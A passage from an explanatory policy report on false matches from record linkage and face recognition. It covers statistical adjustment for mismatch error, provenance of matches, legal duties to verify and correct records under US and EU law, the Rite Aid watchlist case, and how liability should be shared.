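Using the scores removed over a third of the error left by the simpler adjustment. Adding each person's group as a further clue to false links barely helped by itself. The rest of the error disappeared only after also removing the assumption that outcomes in the false links followed the same pattern as outcomes in the data as a whole. That version still used both the scores and the groups, so an agency that passes on scores should also say which kinds of people its system links less reliably.

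The scores in this simulation were informative by design. Real ones can be badly wrong, as fastLink's were on the Italian survey data.

Adjustment can also make a good analysis worse. Bukke and Slawski deliberately mismatched some of the 2008 and 2010 incomes of 1,000 Italians. In the correct data, each extra euro of income in 2008 was associated with 81 cents more in 2010. With half the pairs wrong, the unadjusted estimate was 12 cents and the adjusted one was 76. But with only 5% wrong, the unadjusted estimate was 80 cents and the adjusted one was 94. The test didn't use link scores, so the method estimated the likely errors from the incomes themselves, and it overcorrected when there were few errors.

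Slawski (2025), in *Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error*, studied estimates of a treatment's effect, such as the effect of a training scheme on earnings. In simulations with a true effect of 3 and a third of the links wrong, analyses that ignored the wrong links were off by between 0.28 and 2.61 on average. The best adjusted estimate was off by no more than 0.01, but only if the analyst had correctly described how the outcome depends on everything else. When that description was wrong, the adjusted estimates were off by 6% to 14%.

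In that situation, when a human reviewer had checked 1,000 of the 10,000 links, Slawski could reduce the average error to about 1%, but the estimates varied more than five times as much from one simulation to the next. The simulations also assumed that the reviewer never made a mistake, which is unrealistic for face matches.

These methods correct averages over many people. An official can't use them to determine whether the match on Clara is right, but the same information about the match's quality would help the official decide how much more evidence to ask for.

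### Objections to passing on provenance

One objection is that provenance can expose secret sources. The date and angle of an image could reveal a hidden camera, and a detailed report could identify an informant. Agencies can leave out such details and still send an arbitrary identifier for each source, so that recipients can tell when two reports share a source without learning what it is.

Even this can help identify an informant if an agency uses one identifier for everything they say. A recipient who sees it on reports of three private meetings could work out who attended all three. Using a new identifier for each piece of information avoids that, but makes several reports from one informant look independent. The originator could instead keep the list of sources and tell recipients only whether two particular reports share one. This would protect the informant better, but recipients would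 have to ask each time.

Provenance also creates more personal data. Clara's two rivals are probably innocent, and sending their names with the match would spread suspicion to them. The recipient needs only the number of rivals and their scores. The police do need a list of everyone who received the match, so that they can withdraw it, but the list also preserves the fact that Clara was once a suspect. Storing the list under the identifier, with her name in a separate file that few people can open, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

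A detailed record may also make a bad match look better than it is. An official could easily misread a score of 0.83 as an 83% chance that the match is correct. The LaunderBench results show how closely models can follow a wrong label, and Howard and colleagues found that people are open to suggestion too. A digital signature would let a recipient check that nobody had altered the record since the originator sent it, but it would not show that the match is correct. The record should therefore state what nobody has checked, as the line about Clara's whereabouts does.

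The most practical objection is that officials won't read the provenance. Some American police officers may already overlook the single-line instruction to call the Threat Screening Center when a name matches the watchlist. Officials who have to fill in ten fields may also enter whatever the form accepts, as election clerks did when they entered the first of the month because they didn't know a voter's birthday.

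Software can reduce how much of the provenance an official has to read. It could copy the scores and versions from the matcher, so that nobody has to type them, and hide an expired match until the originator renews it. It could also stop the pass office from opening a match that the police have shared only for a theft investigation. An official would then need to read only the claim, the human checks and the rival candidates, which total fewer than 60 words in Clara's case.

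## Duties to correct a match and tell those who received it

Suppose another woman admits taking the bag at Central Station. Good provenance would let the transport police find every record that derives from their match on Clara Novak, but it would not require anyone to change those records.

A correction duty is an obligation to repair a wrong record and to tell everyone who received it. The police could do the first without the second by deleting the match from their own files and never contacting the airport. Two other duties apply before anyone discovers a mistake. The sender should check a match before passing it on, which might have shown the police that they had misdated the video. The recipient should verify the match before acting on it. For the airport's pass office, that would mean finding out where Clara was on 4 May.

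### Checking before sending, verifying before acting

The Privacy Act usually requires a US federal agency to make reasonable efforts to ensure that a record about a person is accurate, complete and up to date before sending it out. But the rule, set out in the US Department of Justice's *The Privacy Act of 1974*, does not apply when the recipient is another federal agency. It therefore didn't require the FBI to check what it sent to the State Department, whose officials revoked Rahinah Ibrahim's visa because of an FBI investigation. The Act wouldn't have helped Ibrahim in other ways either, because it protects only US citizens and permanent residents.

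European police have a broader duty under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), known as the Law Enforcement Directive. It requires EU countries to make their police check the quality of personal data, as far as practicable, before sending it to anyone. As far as possible, the police must also separate facts from personal assessments and attach whatever the recipient needs to judge how accurate, reliable and current the data is. Clara's date of birth is a fact, while the examiner's view that she resembles the woman in the video is an assessment. A force could use this rule to justify sending the score, the threshold and the number of rivals with every match. But the directive doesn't list these fields, and a busy force could use the words "as far as possible" as an excuse to leave them out.

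The most demanding rule on verification is in the part of the Privacy Act that covers "matching programs". These are computer comparisons of federal payroll files, or of other records to check who is entitled to federal benefits or to recover debts from benefit programmes. If a comparison suggests that Maria has an undeclared bank account, the agency can't stop her payments until it has independently verified that she had the money and could use it, told her what it found and given her time to reply, usually 30 days. An agency must also stop supplying data if it has reason to believe that the recipient is ignoring these rules.

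A board within the agency can waive independent verification if the information covers only a person's identity and the benefits another agency pays them, and the board is highly confident that the information is accurate. The waiver can let identity errors through, because a false link can attach an accurate payment record to the wrong person. Maria would still get the notice and the time to reply.

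None of this applies to a police face search or an airport watchlist. An American who may lose a federal benefit therefore has a clearer right to have a match verified first than one who may miss a flight or spend a night in jail. The need for speed explains part of the difference, because police can't give a suspect 30 days' notice of an arrest, but it doesn't justify exempting them from verifying a match when they have had the video for weeks.

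### Repairing a record and telling its recipients

The laws differ most in what they require after somebody corrects a record.

| Law | Who must tell past recipients | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US Privacy Act | The federal agency that corrected the record | Agencies can exempt criminal investigation files |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | The credit bureau | The consumer has to ask, and to name the recipients |
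| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The company or public body that corrected the record | It need not do so if this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
| EU Law Enforcement Directive | The police force or other authority that corrected the record | Some authorities that receive data for a particular inquiry do not count as recipients |

The Privacy Act requires agencies to keep a ledger of most disclosures, showing the date, nature and purpose of each, and the recipient's name and address. Agencies must keep each entry for at least five years or for the life of the record, whichever is longer. When an agency corrects a record at the person's request, it must tell every recipient of that record listed in the ledger. The rule refers only to corrections made through the procedure for such requests, so it does not expressly cover mistakes an agency finds itself.

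Under the US Privacy Act, agencies that enforce criminal law can exempt their investigation files from the duty to send corrections, but they must still record whom they disclosed the files to. The FBI could therefore have a complete list of the agencies that received a false match and no duty under the Act to contact any of them. Where the Act applies, a person can win damages for an inaccurate record only if the agency acted intentionally or wilfully.

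A draft revision of the Act, in *Appendix B*, would have given people two lists on request. The first named recipients the agency could reasonably be expected to send a correction to. The second named recipients it knew about but could not reasonably be expected to reach, which would have let people warn them directly.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act is better at correcting errors than at notifying those who received them. Under the US Code (2017), a credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a disputed item, and must delete or amend it if it is wrong or the bureau can't verify it. The bureau then tells the supplier about the change. It must also have procedures to stop the item from reappearing, a common problem with false links, and can't put it back unless the supplier certifies that it is accurate. The US Code also bars suppliers from sending information that they know or have good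 reason to believe is wrong. A supplier that finds a mistake after a dispute must report it to every nationwide bureau to which it sent the information.

A credit bureau has to tell past buyers of a report about a correction only if the consumer asks and names them, and they received the report within the past six months, or two years for employers. Sergio Ramirez knew which car dealership had seen the terrorist alert on his credit report, but someone who was refused a flat without explanation might not know whom to name.

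Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation to tell each recipient of the data about a correction or deletion without waiting for the person to ask, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the person asks who the recipients are, the organisation must tell them.

Police work falls under the Law Enforcement Directive rather than the GDPR. A force that discovers it has sent incorrect data must tell the recipient without delay. When a force corrects data that came from elsewhere, it must also tell the originator, and any recipients it notifies must correct, delete or restrict their copies. Forces must also log disclosures and, as far as possible, the identity of each recipient.

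These rules depend on somebody noticing the mistake, often the person concerned. In a *Shadow evaluation report* for the campaign group EDRi, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, Le Querrec and colleagues (2026) examined how five EU countries apply the directive. All five restricted people's rights over their police data more broadly than the directive does, and some refused access to whole categories of data without looking at the individual case. Most of the research dates from 2023 and 2024, so some of the countries' rules may have changed.

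A police force could also argue that its record of a mistaken match is not "inaccurate" and needs no correction. If the transport police recorded that software gave Clara a score of 0.83, that record remains true after another woman confesses. TransUnion similarly argued in Ramirez's case that "potential match" was not technically false. A duty to withdraw any match that the sender no longer believes would avoid this argument.

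### A withdrawal that did not arrive

Police forces do not always tell each other properly when they withdraw data, as the case of Frank van der Linde shows. He is a Dutch activist with no criminal record, whom the Dutch police had listed as a potential terrorist. In 2018 they sent his data to the German federal police and to Europol, the EU's police agency. According to EDRi's *Rather delete than comply*, they later withdrew it but did not properly inform Europol, which kept data it should have deleted.

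When van der Linde asked to see his file, the Dutch police suggested that deleting it could be "a solution to the problem". Europol removed the data from its operational database and told him it held nothing he was entitled to see. Statewatch's *Europol told to hand over personal data to Dutch activist* (2022) reports that a copy survived, and that two Europol officers eventually took it to the EU's data protection supervisor in Brussels on a secure laptop. After almost two years, the supervisor ordered Europol to give van der Linde the information he was entitled to, but set no deadline and imposed no penalty.

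As with the police report on Nick's arrest in Florida, deletion would have destroyed evidence van der Linde needed, including records of who else had received his data. A force should therefore delete or seal the working copy but keep the disclosure ledger and any evidence the person has asked for until the request is resolved.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act deals mainly with faulty systems, not individual false matches. The company that supplies a high-risk system, such as face recognition for police searches, must state how accurate it is and design it to keep logs. If the company finds that the system breaks the Act's requirements, it must fix, disable or withdraw it and tell the organisations that use it. This could help if a software update produced thousands of false matches. But the Act would not require anyone to tell the airport about Clara,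 so her case would still depend on data protection law. The Act also adds to the duty to verify by requiring two people to confirm some identifications before anyone acts on them.

The amendment that postponed these requirements to December 2027 also extends the legal grounds for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could make it easier to find out which groups a system falsely matches most often.

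### How a correction can travel

Suppose a false match has passed from its originator through a chain of four other institutions. The originator could tell the first and rely on each one to forward the correction to the next. If each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time, the correction reaches the last institution 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the time. The originator could instead use a ledger of recipients to contact all four directly. If each message has a 90% chance of arriving, and the originator makes a second, independent attempt when the first fails, each institution has a 1 − 0.1², or 99%, chance of receiving the correction.

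| Method | Fourth holder gets the correction | All four get it |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarding, one attempt per hop | 66% | 66% |
| Direct notice, one attempt each | 90% | 66% |
| Forwarding, with a retry at each hop | 96% | 96% |
| Direct notice, with a retry for each holder | 99% | 96% |

Direct notice helps the holders at the end of the chain, but it doesn't make it more likely that all four get the correction unless the originator also retries. Recipients have to acknowledge the message so that the originator knows whom to contact again. The retry also has to be independent of the first attempt. If half of the failures are due to wrong addresses, sending the same message twice reaches each holder only about 95% of the time.

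The ledger must also list every holder. The Privacy Act only requires an agency to record its own disclosures, so the originator may know about the first holder but not the other three. If each recipient reported onward transfers to the originator 90% of the time, the originator would know about the fourth holder 90% of the time, and direct notice with a retry would reach that holder about 89% of the time. Forwarding the notice with a retry at each hop would reach the fourth holder more often. This method needs no central ledger because each institution only has to know where it sent the match.

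The originator can also publish a list of withdrawn identifiers, such as TP-1182-M1 for the match on Clara, which recipients check every day or before each use. The originator doesn't need to know who the recipients are, and a stranger can't learn anything about Clara from the identifiers. With daily checks, a withdrawal takes half a day on average to reach a recipient. But this works only for records that still carry the identifier, and the airport official's four-word note doesn't.

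Finally, a match can lapse unless the originator renews it. If matches last 90 days, a false one lasts an average of 45 days after the originator discovers the mistake, even if every correction message fails. Expiry alone is slow, but it works well as a backup to direct notice. If direct notice reaches 99% of holders at once and the match lapses for the rest, the average delay is about 11 hours per holder.

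### Rite Aid's shared watchlist

Rite Aid, the American pharmacy chain, used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters and other "persons of interest". The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, described the system in the complaint that led to the company's five-year ban. Rite Aid settled, so no court tested the complaint's allegations at trial.

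According to the FTC's complaint (2023), Rite Aid put at least tens of thousands of people on a watchlist that its stores shared. It trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the enrolled pictures indefinitely, though many were blurred or badly lit. When the system matched someone on camera to an entry, staff got a phone alert with the watchlist picture, the camera image and an instruction, but usually no confidence score. For most entries, the instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

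Because Rite Aid stores shared the list, one bad picture could cause problems across the country. In five days, a single entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, and staff asked several customers to leave because of it. Another entry, from a store in the Bronx, produced over 1,000 alerts in about two months, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded the outcome of fewer than 3% of that entry's alerts, each time as a "bad match", and Rite Aid kept the entry active.

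Rite Aid could easily have sent a correction to its stores, because deleting one entry would have removed it everywhere. But staff in the stores did not record the outcome of about two-thirds of all alerts, and Rite Aid did not act on the outcomes they did record. A rule that suspended any entry after five consecutive reports of a bad match would rarely have suspended a useful entry early on. If half of an entry's alerts were correct, all five reports in a run would be bad by chance only 3% of the time.

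Rite Aid did not have to pay a fine but had to notify third parties of the complaint and the order, according to Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023). HIPAA Journal reports that the company had 45 days to delete the photographs and videos. The FTC announced that Rite Aid also had to delete any algorithms developed from the pictures and direct third parties to delete theirs.

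If Rite Aid uses such a system again, it must tell customers when it adds them to a watchlist or acts against them because of a match, and it must answer their complaints in writing. The terms the FTC announced did not require the company to trace customers whom staff had already wrongly accused, or to tell the police which earlier calls had followed a false match. It might not have been able to, since most entries on the watchlist had no name and staff often didn't know whom they had stopped.

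### Why a sender owes a correction

The argument that anyone who passes on a match owes its correction has five steps:

1. A recipient acts on a match partly because somebody sent it.
2. If the match is false, the sender has therefore helped to put an innocent person at risk, even if it was careful.
3. Once the sender learns of the mistake, it can reduce the risk by telling the recipient.
4. The recipient and the innocent person may have no other way to find out.
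5. Anyone who has helped to put a person at risk should take reasonable steps to remove the risk, especially when others can't.

It follows that every sender in the chain, not only the originator, owes a correction to its own recipients. The second and fifth steps hold even if a sender was careful and did nothing wrong, just as a carmaker that discovers a fault in its brakes should warn the owners even if nobody could have foreseen the fault. Whether the sender also owes compensation is a separate question, and carelessness may well matter there.

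The fourth step is not always true. The police in Fargo had the bank video that West Fargo had never used in a search, so they could test the match on Angela Lipps better than the sender could. That is a good reason to make recipients verify matches and report mistakes back, but it doesn't excuse a sender who knows about a mistake from telling them.

The most common objection is the staff time these duties would take. Suppose an agency shares 10,000 matches a year, 5% turn out to be false, and four institutions hold each one. The agency would have to send 2,000 notices, which would take 167 hours at five minutes each, and much less if software sent them. If a tenth of the notices led recipients to spend three hours reviewing a decision, that would add 600 hours, but in those cases somebody may have lost a job or be in jail because of the match. An exception for disproportionate effort makes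 more sense for a recipient that looked at the match years ago and kept nothing.

Secrecy is a better reason to withhold a correction from the person matched than from other agencies. Those agencies already have the match, and the sender can withdraw an identifier without giving a reason or revealing its source. The Privacy Act's exemption is wider than this concern justifies, because it lets an agency withhold a correction even from officials who received the original accusation. A withdrawal could occasionally reveal that an informant had changed their story, and in those cases the originator might wait and withdraw several matches together.

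Corrections are harder to enforce when a match has gone to an ally. American judges can't order Australia to delete an entry about Ibrahim, and Canada could not make the United States take Maher Arar off its lists. The sender can still pass on the correction, ask for an acknowledgement and record the answer. It could also stop sharing with an ally that ignores corrections, as the Privacy Act requires in benefit matching. That threat is less believable when the next message may be about a bomb, so a government might threaten to withhold only weak or unconfirmed matches. Since the sender can't guarantee the result, its duty is to tell the ally and to object if the ally does nothing.

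A broad duty to correct could also remove true records. Credit bureaus must delete items they can't verify. That rule suits doubtful debts, but police who followed it could lose their only lead to a murderer. The Law Enforcement Directive has a better rule for police. If a person disputes a record and nobody can establish whether it is accurate, the police restrict its use instead of deleting it. A restricted match on Clara could stay in the theft file, with a warning, while the airport lost access to it.

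Guilty people can also ask for corrections. Credit bureaus may reject frivolous disputes, but must tell the consumer why within five business days. A forged correction is more dangerous, because a system that quickly removes false matches from every database would also quickly remove a wanted man's warrant. Recipients should check that a withdrawal came from the institution that sent the match, for example by its digital signature. They could also suspend the match immediately but wait a few days to delete it, which would give that institution time to notice a forgery.

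### Who should pay when nobody corrects a match

Originators, recipients and vendors can each prevent different mistakes. The originator knows which picture it used and can withdraw the match, so it should be liable if it hides a known weakness or fails to pass on a correction. Making it liable for everything that follows would be harsher, since it doesn't control how others use the match, and might lead it to share fewer matches, including correct ones.

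The recipient of a match decides whether to make the arrest or refuse the visa, and has the last chance to check the match. The person harmed also usually knows who made that decision, but may never learn who ran the search. However, a recipient can't discover a weakness that the originator concealed or that the software doesn't show.

Vendors know the most about their software's error rates and decide what its screens show. They should answer for faults that users can't see, such as a broken update or the lack of a score they had promised, but they try to avoid this responsibility through contracts. Alerts from Rite Aid's first vendor carried a disclaimer with the words "you assume the cost of any correction". Such a term can settle whether the vendor or the store pays, but a customer whom staff threw out never agreed to it.

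Splitting the cost of a wrong match equally can leave nobody with a financial reason to check, even though it sounds fair. Suppose one match in 500 leads to a wrongful arrest that does $100,000 of harm, an average of $200 per match. A $50 check by the recipient would prevent 80% of that harm, or $160 per match. If the recipient is liable for all the harm, the check is worth paying for. If it shares liability equally with an originator and a vendor, the check saves it about $53, barely more than the check costs. With a fourth party, the saving falls to $40, and the recipient would lose money by checking.

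A better arrangement would let the injured person claim the full amount from the recipient that acted without verifying the match. The recipient could then recover money from an originator that hid a weakness or failed to send a correction, or from a vendor whose software was faulty. If the recipient verified the match properly and the originator failed to withdraw it, the person should be able to claim directly from the originator. Each party would then pay for the mistakes it could have prevented.

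The arrangement still works only if somebody can pay. Rite Aid was already bankrupt when the FTC filed its complaint, and it filed for bankruptcy again in May 2025. Governments rarely run out of money, but the law often protects them from claims. Under the Privacy Act, an agency that carelessly fails to send a correction owes no damages. Congress could reasonably keep that protection for difficult judgements about whether two faces match, but remove it when an agency fails to contact the recipients listed in a ledger, since contacting them requires no judgement.
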